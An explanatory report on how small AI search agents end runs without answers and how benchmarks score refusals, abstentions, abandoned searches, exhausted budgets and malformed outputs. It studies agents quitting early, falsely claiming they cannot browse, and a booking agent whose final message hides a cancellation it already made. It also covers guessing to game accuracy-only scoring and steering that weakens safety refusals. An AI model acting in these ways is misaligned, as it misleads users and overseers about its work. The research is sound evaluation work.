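# When small AI search agents return no answer, and what that does to benchmark accuracy

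## How search agents work and how their answers are scored

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by running a series of searches. After reading each set of results, it chooses its next query or stops searching. An older method, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches documents once and then has the model write an answer from them.

Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Some runs end without an answer because the agent declines to give one, gives up early, uses up its searches, or writes something the scoring software cannot read. Most benchmarks count these non-answers as wrong, so accuracy alone does not show how many there were.

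### One question from start to finish

*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, works through a question that asks for the title of a research publication. The publication appeared before June 2023 and mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. The search is hard because each clue alone fits a huge number of papers, but checking a proposed answer is easy because it takes only three web pages.

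A run might go as follows, though only the question and the pages are real and the route between them is invented. The model receives the question and instructions that it can use a search tool any number of times. It writes a few lines of reasoning and then a query, perhaps "food science review cultural traditions culinary innovation 2023". Separate software runs the query and adds the top results to the model's input. One result is an abstract about the world's breads and their ties to ritual and belief, dated 17 May 2023. The model opens that page and finds the authors' names. It searches for one of them and finds a staff page at an institute in West Bengal, then searches for another and finds a doctorate from University College Dublin. It then stops searching and gives the paper's title as its answer.

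Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, write such a run as a sequence:

(s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ, aₙ, oₙ, ŷ)

Here s is a thought, a is an action, o is what the search tool returned, and ŷ is the final answer. The main actions are to search and to answer, and after each turn the software checks which one the model has written. After a search, it adds the results to everything the model has seen so far and starts another turn. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a maximum number of turns, which prevents it from searching forever. If the model reaches the maximum without answering, there may be no ŷ to score.

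The harness is the code and prompts that run the searches, set the limits and read the final answer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and its harness together. The same model can get a different score in a different harness.

The search budget is the largest number of searches or tool calls that the harness allows on one question. (A tool call is any request to outside software, so opening a page can count as one.) Budgets vary a lot. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), which tested twelve search agents on artificially generated documents, allowed 100 tool calls per question, while *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) allowed 15. Both tested DR-Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model. When Rousseau and colleagues recomputed their results at smaller budgets, the ranking of agents by correct answers became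 reasonably stable only at around 50 calls. A ranking made at 15 calls may therefore partly reflect which agents finish quickly.

The other setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts or answers. Providers usually offer low, medium and high. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, at all three levels with the same search tool:

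| Reasoning effort | Searches per question | Share of supporting documents found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 | 17% | 13% |
| Medium | 13.6 | 41% | 30% |
| High | 23.9 | 49% | 35% |

The model's weights are identical in all three rows. At low effort, it stops after about two searches, and its accuracy is well under half its accuracy at high effort. A score for "gpt-oss-20B" that doesn't name the effort level leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

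A model can also answer some questions correctly from memory. In closed-book answering, the model gets the question but no search tool, so any correct answer is either remembered or guessed. Rousseau and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, an older set of questions that take a couple of steps through Wikipedia to answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, a cheap commercial model, got 54 to 56% of them right. On BrowseComp-Plus questions like the one about bread, it got 0%, and none of the other models they tried got above 2%. Large models can do better closed-book. Chen and colleagues measured 26% for GPT-5 and 20% for OpenAI's o3, though they suspect that both saw the questions in training. When a small agent answers a BrowseComp-Plus question correctly, it has nearly always found the answer by searching.

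### From the last message to a mark

Scoring the agent's last message requires finding the answer in it and then deciding whether that answer is right.

Scoring often starts with a parser, a piece of code that looks for the answer in an agreed place. The open agents in *DeepStress* write their queries between one pair of tags and their final answer between another. If the closing answer tag is missing, the parser returns no answer, even when the correct answer appears a few lines earlier in the model's reasoning. Commercial models mostly send their search queries through the provider's structured channel instead of using tags.

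The second job usually goes to a judge, a separate language model that receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. In BrowseComp-Plus, the judge also does some of the parser's work. The agent's prompt asks for an explanation, an "Exact Answer" and a confidence percentage. The judge, GPT-4.1, copies out the exact answer and marks it "yes" or "no" against the reference. If it finds no exact answer, it is instructed to write "None". "None" does not match the title of the bread paper, so the judge marks it "no", as it would a wrong title, and the verdict does not show whether the agent gave a wrong answer or none. Rousseau and colleagues changed the judge's prompt to allow a third verdict, for responses that admit to not knowing, and counted unreadable and over-budget runs separately before judging.

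Code can also score a response, by searching it for the reference answer. According to Anthropic, code is fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject valid answers in an unexpected form, while a language model handles variation but can score the same answer differently each time and needs checking against human judgement. In practice, the choice changes scores by a few percentage points. Chen and colleagues scored GPT-5's answers both ways and got 65% with string matching and 70% with a language model as judge. Search-R1, an open agent, scored slightly higher with string matching (11.8%) than with the judge (10.4%), presumably because a response can contain the right words without giving them as its answer. Differences in effort and budget can change scores much more than the scoring method does.

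### What counts as small

Developers measure the size of open models in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There is no agreed cut-off for a small model. Liu and colleagues set it at 4 billion parameters and call a 7-billion-parameter model large. That would exclude many of the agents that researchers build on a modest budget, so this report uses "small" for open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters. This range includes gpt-oss-20B and the open agents in *DeepStress*, which have between 3 and 8 billion.

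"Small" also covers the cheap tiers of commercial model families. Their makers do not publish model sizes, so this report uses price as a rough guide, although price also reflects efficiency and competition. *DeepStress* includes two of these models, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-mini. A more recent example is GPT-6 Luna, which Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, places in the company's lower tier. According to the price table in Simon Willison's 2026 blog post on the "new price war" between AI companies, Luna costs $0.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $0.50 per million of output. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, costs a hundred times as much for both. GPT-5 Nano dates from August 2025, and Willison calls it far weaker than Luna, so results for the older cheap models may not apply to the newer ones.

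Small agents can be good at search. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers 44.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly. On average over ten benchmarks, it beats open agents nearly ten times its size. By comparison, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model from early 2026, scores 83.7% on BrowseComp when working as a single agent.

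### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. The questions are meant to be hard to answer and easy to check. Each has a short answer, so a judge can compare an agent's response with a reference. Agents search the live web for the answers.

Searching the live web makes the test realistic, but it also makes failures hard to explain. Web pages appear, change and vanish, so the same question can be easier in March than in June. Search companies do not disclose how they rank results and may change the ranking without notice. Answers also leak, and Anthropic lowered the Claude Opus 4.6 score slightly, from 83.97%, after an improved check found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. When an agent returns no answer, nobody can be certain whether the evidence was available that day.

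Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built BrowseComp-Plus to remove this uncertainty. They kept the questions and replaced the web with a fixed collection of documents. To assemble it, they gave o3 each question and its answer and asked for pages that supported every clue. They dropped questions if o3 found no evidence or a page would not download, which left 1,005. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported the clues and searching for replacements where they did not, which left 830 questions. The researchers also needed documents that could mislead an agent, so they had another model split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and kept the results as distractors. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents.

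The document labels matter most for tracing failures. Questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support the clues, and 2.9 gold documents, which contain the answer. For any failed run, a researcher can check whether the agent retrieved a gold document. If it did but gave no answer, the problem was in reading the documents or deciding on an answer; otherwise, the problem started with the search. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B found only 17% of the evidence documents on average, which suggests that the problem was its searching and that it probably had little evidence to work with in most of its failures.

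Chen and colleagues also used the labels to check that the questions could be answered from the corpus. They gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. Annotators reviewed the other 6.5% and confirmed that the documents contained the information needed. So when an agent working on BrowseComp-Plus reports that "the answer cannot be found", it is wrong about the corpus, though the few results it has seen may not contain the answer.

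The standard search tool returns five documents per query and shows the agent only the first 512 tokens of each. For 86.5% of questions, at least one gold document contains the answer in those tokens. For the rest, the agent may have to infer the answer from elsewhere, unless the harness also provides a tool for opening whole documents. Adding that tool raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35% to 44%.

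A fixed corpus also lets researchers change one part of the system at a time, such as the retriever, the program that picks documents for a query. On the same questions and documents, GPT-5 scores 56% with BM25, a classic keyword method, and 70% with a modern retriever that compares meanings. On the live web, a 14-point gap between two agents could come entirely from their search engines, and readers couldn't tell from the scores.

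BrowseComp-Plus has about 100,000 documents, far fewer than the web, so Chen and colleagues also tested a collection enlarged to almost 9.8 million with general web pages. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model just above the small range, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the modern retriever, but the researchers reached the same conclusions about which retrievers and agents were better. The role of o3 in building the benchmark is harder to correct for. It proposed the first set of pages, so the surviving questions may lean towards evidence that a similar model can find. BrowseComp-Plus is better suited to explaining why an agent failed than to predicting how often it will fail on the open web.

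### Forty out of a hundred

Even with a fixed corpus and a careful judge, the headline figure on both benchmarks is accuracy. Suppose two agents each get 40 of 100 questions right. The first gives wrong answers to the other 60, while the second gives 5 wrong answers and returns nothing for the remaining 55. Both score 40%. Someone who relies on the first agent's answers will be misled 60 times in 100. The second agent will mislead them only 5 times in 45 answers, but it leaves more than half of the questions unanswered.

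## The different things a non-answer can mean

When an agent returns nothing for 55 questions out of 100, the right fix depends on the cause. Identifying the cause requires the agent's final text and sometimes the full record of the run, which lists every query, result, error and limit.

### Five endings to one search

Suppose the question about the bread paper goes to several agents, each with a budget of 100 tool calls. None of them gets any credit, but their runs end in different ways. (All of these endings are invented.)

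In a refusal, the model treats the request as one it should not or may not carry out. For example, one agent writes, "I'm sorry, but I can't help identify private individuals from details of their careers." This is a refusal because the stated reason concerns permission, so more searching would not change the outcome. Refusals are easy to mistake for abstentions because both tend to begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't".

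In an abstention, the agent says that it doesn't know the answer or lacks the evidence for one. It might write, "I found several papers on bread and ritual, but I couldn't connect any of their authors to West Bengal, so I don't know the title." If it writes only "I can't answer that," the response could be either an abstention or a refusal.

An agent might stop after three searches, with 97 calls left and a promising abstract unopened, and write, "I was unable to identify the publication from the available sources." This is premature abandonment: ending a search without an answer while budget remains and further searching is still worthwhile. The statement is also an abstention, and a reader who sees nothing else will assume it was justified. The reader would need the search record to see how little work the agent did. The remaining budget is easy to check, but deciding whether another search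 was worthwhile takes judgement.

In budget exhaustion, the agent reaches the search limit without having answered. The record might end with the 100th call, the query "bread science review three authors Dublin doctorate". The harness stops the run there, so there is no final message. Someone who looks only at the blank output may suspect a delivery failure, but the call counter shows that the agent reached the limit.

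A delivery failure is a run that ends with an answer that is absent, cut off or in a form the scorer cannot read. Suppose an agent finds the right title and writes it on a line labelled "Exact answer:", but puts the label in bold. In raw text, the line now starts with two asterisks instead of the words the parser requires. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) reports 23 answers that the scorer could not accept because Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model with 30 billion parameters, gave them in bold. To identify a delivery failure, a researcher has to compare the raw output with the format the parser requires. A blank output is most easily mistaken for budget exhaustion, and a scorer result of "None" for abstention.

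These kinds of non-answer can overlap, because they describe different things about a run. Refusal and abstention describe what the agent wrote, while premature abandonment and budget exhaustion describe when it stopped. In some Nemotron runs, Pagadala and colleagues gave the model a passage with the decisive evidence at the start. In 19 of 51 such runs, it still searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds. The harness then removed the search tool and told the model to answer, and it returned a blank. Those runs both exhausted the budget and failed to deliver an answer. It makes sense to record both facts, since getting the model to search less and getting it to produce a working final message would need separate fixes.

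Researchers also use the same words for different things. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets, defines abstention broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers, but distinguishes it from refusal on policy or safety grounds. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on tasks such as booking travel, counts an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstention, but not a silent halt. In *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), "refusal" means any appropriate way of not answering a flawed question, excluding safety refusals. This is mostly what other researchers call abstention, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing abstention or refusal rates.

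### Refusal and abstention inside the model

Refusals and abstentions can sound alike, so they might be the same behaviour with different stated reasons. Researchers can test this by examining a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a prompt.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, did this with three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They collected answerable and unanswerable questions of three types: questions about a passage that lacks the answer, maths problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. For each type, they averaged the activations h at the end of the prompt and took the difference:

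v = mean(h for unanswerable questions) − mean(h for answerable questions)

The result is a direction in activation space. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to extract the main component shared by the three directions. They built a refusal direction the same way from harmful and harmless requests.

To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations while the model was writing:

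h ← h + αv̂

Here v̂ is the abstention direction scaled to length one, and α sets its strength. Adding this direction made the models abstain on 78 to 100% of the questions they had previously answered. Adding a random direction of the same strength made them abstain on at most 13%.

The two directions also produced different kinds of reply. One test question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). With the abstention direction added, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person. With the refusal direction, it replied, "I can't provide information on that." Across the three models, 87 to 96% of valid replies under the abstention direction cited a problem such as missing information or a false premise. Under the refusal direction, 96 to 100% sounded like safety refusals, though the researchers sorted replies by stock phrases and treat that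 share as an upper bound.

The abstention and refusal directions overlap, however. Their cosine similarity was between 0.25 and 0.68, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention direction, the models also answered 72 to 100% of harmful requests, up from almost none. Removing the part that the abstention direction shares with the refusal direction cut this figure from 72 to 40% in Qwen 3.5 and from 100 to 42% in Gemma 3, but only from 88 to 87% in Llama. The overlap therefore explains some, but not all, of the link between the two behaviours.

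In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a closer relationship between declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety. They wrote 213 sets of matched prompts. A set might ask for the phone number of someone who does not exist, which no model could know, and for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. Each of these requests came with a similar one that the model could properly answer. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the directions for the two kinds of declining had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Features specific to each kind appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then settles on the reason.

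Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found a similar link in a smaller model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, they worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and built separate steering directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Steering with any one direction also affected the model's responses in the other two cases.

Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement over how close the two behaviours are. Lim and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so their refusal direction may also reflect differences in topic. Son and colleagues matched their prompts closely and reported the layer with the strongest agreement. Both sets of results fit a model that has a general tendency to withhold an answer and more specific signals about why. Lim and colleagues also found that adding the abstention direction made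 models withhold answers in small talk, where they had no reason to abstain, which is another hint of that general tendency.

Labeling refusals and abstentions separately is therefore reasonable, but a developer who trains an agent to abstain less should check whether it now also refuses harmful requests less often. The model had no search tool in any of these experiments, so they don't establish what happens inside an agent that gives up after 50 queries.

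Lim and colleagues also separated two forms of abstention. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, answered two independent questions about each response: did it express doubt, a lack of information or a false premise, and did it offer a concrete answer? They call a response a full abstention if it only does the first, and a partial abstention if it does both. With the abstention direction added, the split varied a lot by model:

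| Model | Full abstention | Partial abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 83% | 13% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28% | 60% |

Counting full and partial abstentions together would give Qwen an abstention rate of 88%, not far below the others, even though it offered some kind of answer most of the time. Of its 180 partial abstentions, 173 rejected the question's premise rather than offering a hedged guess. A scorer could count a response like "The answer is no one" as either an abstention or a wrong answer.

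### Three ways of sorting the same endings

Rousseau and colleagues used five outcomes for *DeepStress*: correct, incorrect, abstention, over budget and missing answer tag. Code assigns the last two, and the judge marks each remaining response correct, incorrect or uncertain.

"Uncertain" covers responses in which the agent doesn't know, lacks information or asks the user for more. A request for clarification therefore counts as an abstention. So does premature abandonment, if the agent says it found nothing, because the judge does not see how many searches came before. A safety refusal has no obvious category, so the judge has to choose between "uncertain" and "incorrect". A response without the closing tag never reaches the judge, so it does not count as an abstention even if it says "I don't know".

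Pagadala and colleagues designed their scheme for models that received documents directly and could not search. In these tests, the conversation often included a wrong answer that the model had given earlier. A judge first decides whether the new response is correct, repeats the earlier error, gives a different wrong answer, or is "abstains or invalid". A fixed rule then splits the last group by asking these questions in order:

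1. Did the generation fail to finish, did the judge's own output turn out to be unreadable, or did the response hit its length limit without an answer line? If so, it is a failure.
2. Does the answer line state an inability to answer, such as "unknown" or "cannot be determined"? If so, it is an abstention.
3. Everything else is "no single answer". This includes responses with several answers, no answer line, or a hedge that the judge would not credit.

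The order prevents a broken response from being counted as a deliberate abstention. If a model hits the length limit while still reasoning, the rule counts the response as a failure, even if the model has just written that the evidence looks insufficient. Of the 5,048 responses in the group, 4,509 were abstentions, so calling the whole group "abstentions" would be correct for about 89% of them. That share could be very different for a search agent that often runs out of turns. The rule also depends on recognisable wording, and the researchers devised it after seeing their main results.

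None of the 889 questions in HopRefusalBench has a valid answer. Some rest on a false premise, some ask for a fact that nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary detail. Xie and colleagues built these flaws into chains of two to five steps, so an agent may have to solve part of the question before it can find the problem. They allowed eight searches, and if an agent uses all eight without producing a final response, the outcome is search exhaustion.

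For every other run, a judge receives the question, the response and the correct reason for declining. The response is a correct refusal if the agent identifies that reason. It is a "pseudo-refusal" if the agent declines for a wrong or vague reason, or because it got stuck on an earlier step that it could have solved. If the agent answers the flawed question, the judge marks a hallucination, even if the agent expressed doubts. Human labels matched the judge's on 75 of 86 responses. The judge was weakest on cases where an agent got stuck on a solvable step, which can look like declining for a vague reason.

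The written rules of the three schemes give different labels to the same invented endings:

| How the run ends | Rousseau and colleagues | Pagadala and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" as the final answer | Abstention | Abstention | Correct refusal or pseudo-refusal, depending on the reason |
| "I can't help with that" as the final answer | No label fits | Abstention | Pseudo-refusal |
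| "Which year do you mean?" | Abstention | No single answer | Correct refusal if the year is the missing detail |
| Two rival answers | Incorrect | No single answer | Hallucination |
| Search limit reached, no text | Over budget | Unreadable, in their separate search tests | Search exhaustion |

None of the schemes has a label for giving up too early. Most of their labels require only the final response and a check of whether the agent reached its limit, but identifying an agent that gave up too early requires knowing what it could still have done.

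### Fewer made-up answers, more exhausted searches

Xie and colleagues ran ten models on HopRefusalBench with and without search. For several of them, search sharply reduced the hallucination rate, which would normally be good news. These four models show why it may not be:

| Model | Hallucinated, without search → with search | Correct refusal, without search → with search | Search exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
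| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.2% → 26.1% | 34.4% → 16.2% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0% → 32.5% | 26.1% → 15.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.3% → 59.8% | 32.5% → 29.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% → 72.7% | 28.5% → 25.2% | 0.1% |

Qwen3.6-27B, the only one of the ten with fewer than 30 billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate of all when it can search. But its correct refusals fell by half, and more than half of its runs ended with no response at all. Its pseudo-refusals also fell, from about 18% to 3%. Added together, correct refusals and pseudo-refusals fell by about 34 percentage points, while hallucinations fell by 21. So most of the exhausted searches took the place of responses in which the model had declined to answer. (These are net changes, and individual questions may have moved in other ways.)

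One of the benchmark's questions produced both kinds of failure. It asks for the last major colony acquired by the country that led the shift to machine-based manufacturing, "powered by the invention Galileo Galilei is most famous for". Galileo did not invent the steam engine, so an agent should point out the error. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger relative, answered "Hong Kong". DeepSeek-V4-Pro made eight searches and returned nothing. A benchmark that reported only hallucinations would rank DeepSeek higher on this question, although it never told the user about the false premise either.

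The size of the effect depends on the setup. Eight searches is a small budget for a five-step question, and Qwen3.6-27B's exhaustion rate rose from 40% on two-step questions to 73% on five-step ones. Xie and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking modes and did not force an answer at the limit. If they had forced one, some of the exhausted runs would presumably have become correct refusals and others hallucinations, so a low hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the exhaustion rate.

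### Hard cases

Some endings are hard to classify even with clear definitions. The final text usually shows whether an agent declined to answer, but whether it had good reason to decline often depends on something outside the text.

An agent may answer, "It is probably *The Science of Bread*, but I could not confirm it." Lim and colleagues would call this a partial abstention. Under the rules of HopRefusalBench, it would be a hallucination, because no answer there can be right. In *DeepStress*, the judge might choose "uncertain" because the agent lacked confirmation, or might compare the proposed title with the reference answer and ignore the hedge. An ordinary benchmark should count it as a committed answer, because the agent has named one title and a user would come away with that title in mind. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent also gives a confidence percentage, so it can express its doubt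 there instead. "It could be this paper or that one" is different, because the agent has not chosen between them.

The final text is enough to make that classification, but a reader would need the full record to tell whether "probably" was based on a page the agent had read or was a guess after a fruitless search.

**Declining to confirm a user's false claim.** In one test by Pagadala and colleagues, the user insisted on a wrong answer and added, "Please confirm it." The model also had passages containing the correct answer. Under this pressure, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. It repeated the user's error in only 4.7% of responses, while its abstentions rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. The researchers note that a refusal to confirm can count as an abstention under their rule. They also changed the speaker and the wording at the same time, so the extra abstentions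 may reflect the request for confirmation as much as the pressure.

"I can't confirm that" can be a sensible reply to the user and still leave the original question unanswered. It is an abstention if the agent's reason is a lack of evidence. Declining to do what the user asked doesn't by itself make the reply a refusal. "No, that's wrong" rejects the claim but doesn't answer the question. If the agent adds the title it believes to be right, it has committed to an answer. A reader can classify all of these replies from the user's message and the final text, without a search log.

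**"I cannot browse the internet", from an agent with a working search tool.** The wording suggests a refusal, but the agent is claiming that it lacks an ability, and the claim is false. A judge that sees only this sentence might reasonably call it an abstention. The record could lead to a different diagnosis:

- If the agent never tried to search, it probably abandoned the question prematurely, since its whole budget was still available.
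- If every search returned an error, the tool was not really working during that run, and an abstention may have been the right response. AGENTABSTAIN includes tool failure among its reasons to abstain.
- If the agent wrote search requests in a format that the harness did not recognise, the fault lies in the connection between them.

A final message can mislead in the opposite direction when an agent does more than answer questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe travel-booking agents that cancel a flight, find they cannot book a suitable replacement, and then report the problem. The last message reads like a careful decision not to proceed, although the agent has already cancelled the flight. For tasks like this, the researchers check the log of tool calls as well as the text, but they judge tasks that only ask for information by the text alone.

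**A correct abstention on an unanswerable question.** One HopRefusalBench question asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of a sports competition. The other clues identify the competition as the Olympics, but the 2050 host is unknown. The best possible response is to say so. This is still a non-answer because it doesn't name a language, but a scorer shouldn't count it as an error. Qwen3.6-27B used all eight searches on this question and returned nothing.

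We can tell from the text whether an agent abstained here, but we need to know about the question to judge whether it should have. Kirichenko and colleagues list six situations where abstaining is appropriate: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear. BrowseComp-Plus questions should not fit any of these, so abstaining on one may be honest but can't be the correct answer.

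The reason for abstaining matters as well. "I couldn't work out which competition you mean" would be a pseudo-refusal on the Olympics question, since that part is solvable. Such mistakes are fairly rare on HopRefusalBench. When models with search declined to answer, they gave the right reason 85 to 98% of the time, depending on the model. GLM-5.1 gave the right reason in 123 of the 125 cases where it declined, but it should have declined to answer all 889 questions.

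## When an agent has stopped searching too soon

An agent has stopped too soon if another search would still have been worth making. After a failed search, a simple rule is to search again if

chance that the next search succeeds × value of an answer > cost of the search

### Seven failed searches

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the answer is findable, meaning that the search tool would return it for some of the queries the agent might write. If it is findable, each search has a 0.2 chance of finding it. If not, every search will fail. Each failure is therefore mild evidence that the agent is wasting its time. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

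0.2 × 0.6(0.8^k) / [0.6(0.8^k) + 0.4]

Here 0.6(0.8^k) is the chance that the answer is findable but k searches have all missed it, and 0.4 is the chance that it was never findable. If an answer is worth 1 and a search costs 0.05, the numbers work out as follows:

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the answer is findable | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected gain from the next search, minus its cost |
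|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12.0% | +0.070 |
| 3 | 43% | 8.7% | +0.037 |
| 6 | 28% | 5.6% | +0.006 |
| 7 | 24% | 4.8% | −0.002 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.3% | −0.047 |

The agent should stop after seven failures. In this example, the chance of success falls with each failure, so if the next search isn't worth making, no later one will be either. Stopping after three failures is too soon. Up to four more searches would find the answer about 26% of the time, and subtracting about 0.18 on average for the searches leaves an expected gain of 0.08.

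This verdict depends on the starting estimate of the chance that the answer can be found. If that chance were only 0.3, the agent should stop after two failed searches. The record of the run would look the same in both cases.

In real searches, the chance of success also changes from one search to the next. In the question about the bread paper, a search that finds only an author's name makes the next search much more likely to find the title. A rule based only on the next search undervalues that kind of progress. But an agent that keeps rewording the same bad query has a much lower chance of success than 0.2 each time.

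### If searching costs nothing

Accuracy-only scoring doesn't penalize searches, so any chance of success justifies another one, even the 0.3% chance after twenty failures. An agent without an answer should therefore keep searching until its budget runs out. With a budget of 100 searches, an agent that quits after three gives up a 43% chance of finding the answer. If an agent uses all its searches without finding the answer, it should guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank unless the benchmark penalizes wrong answers.

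Under accuracy-only scoring, one can argue that an agent always makes a mistake when it returns no answer with budget left. This argument assumes that further searching has no downside, that the agent knows the scoring rule, and that it can judge its chances of finding the answer. If further searching does have a downside, stopping might be the right choice. The other two assumptions affect what kind of mistake it is. For example, an agent that wasn't told the scoring rule can lose accuracy without reasoning badly.

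### Are searches free?

They are free on the leaderboard, but somebody pays for them. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, study the opposite fault to quitting early. They define over-searching as continuing to search when correctness has stopped improving but costs keep rising. To measure it, they give each question a cost:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

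They then divide the total cost by the number of correct responses, counting an abstention as correct if the question has no answer. The weights reflect typical commercial prices.

As the number of search turns allowed to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at around seven turns, while the cost per correct response kept rising. More searching also made the model worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions. Across nine models, adding search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but cut correct abstentions on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

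The point where more searching stops improving accuracy depends on the questions. These questions were mostly much easier than the ones in BrowseComp-Plus, where gpt-oss-20B kept getting more accurate as it went from 14 to 24 searches per question.

Small agents also search for too long. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model up to eight rounds of search on questions that need several facts. The model used all eight rounds on 78 to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset. Their remedy, also called HALT, first lists the facts that a question requires. After each round, a small checking model compares the retrieved text with the list, and the search ends once every fact has support. With lists built from the datasets' own annotations, HALT cut the number of rounds by 20 to 45% and changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. With lists that a model wrote from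 the question alone, it cut the number of rounds by only 2 to 18%.

So the first premise is true of the scoring rule but not of most real uses. A company that pays for every search might reasonably want its agent to give up after seven failures, even though that would lower its benchmark score.

### Does the agent know the rule, and can it judge its prospects?

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested both with a search tool they could break on purpose. When broken, it returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. Seven agents answered HotpotQA questions with a budget of eight actions each. Stopping here means giving an answer, from memory if necessary, rather than returning nothing.

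The basic prompt didn't mention the budget or say that an unanswered question counts as wrong, so an agent that returned no answer broke no instruction. The researchers then tried a prompt that stated both facts, showed a countdown, and allowed answers from memory. Averaged over six patterns of tool failure, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 19% to 33%. Allowing answers from memory had raised it only to 21% by itself, so most of the gain came from the information about the budget and scoring. The other three open models given this prompt also improved, but by less.

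The smaller models used this information crudely, by waiting until the deadline to answer. With a broken tool, the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 51 to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, made roughly twice as many tool calls, and got no more questions right.

The researchers also tried stating a penalty of 0.05 per call and a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the prompt, as in the example above, but this did not make the agents weigh one against the other. The three smaller models still answered at the deadline and did no better than with the budget alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, overreacted and answered almost every question, whatever the searches had returned.

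The third premise, that an agent can judge its prospects, covers several abilities, including recognising a useless result. Zhang and colleagues asked the agents about each result on a separate copy of the conversation, and the agents called a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time.

Predicting success was harder. With a broken tool, Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it kept searching, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its chances of answering correctly from memory.

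The agents were worst at acting on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them without being forced to. When the harness forced it to answer there, it got 114 right. By Llama-3.1-8B's own forecasts, answering immediately was the better choice at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them.

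An agent that acts on its judgments should become more likely to stop as useless results pile up. To test this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that separated the current run of useless results from any useful evidence found earlier. For the three smaller models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers then changed the harness so that after five useless results in a row, the agent could only answer. With this rule, each useless result raised the chance of answering by 0.15 to 0.17, and Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%.

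Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decisions about when to stop searching partly followed the evidence. Even so, it used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer.

Most of these agents tended to search for too long, but Qwen2.5-7B's main problem was answering too early, sometimes after a single useless result. Stopping meant answering in this experiment, so the results don't show how often agents quit without an answer. They do weaken the argument that an agent that quits must have judged further searching hopeless. These agents' judgments had little influence on when they stopped, and the same may be true of agents that quit.

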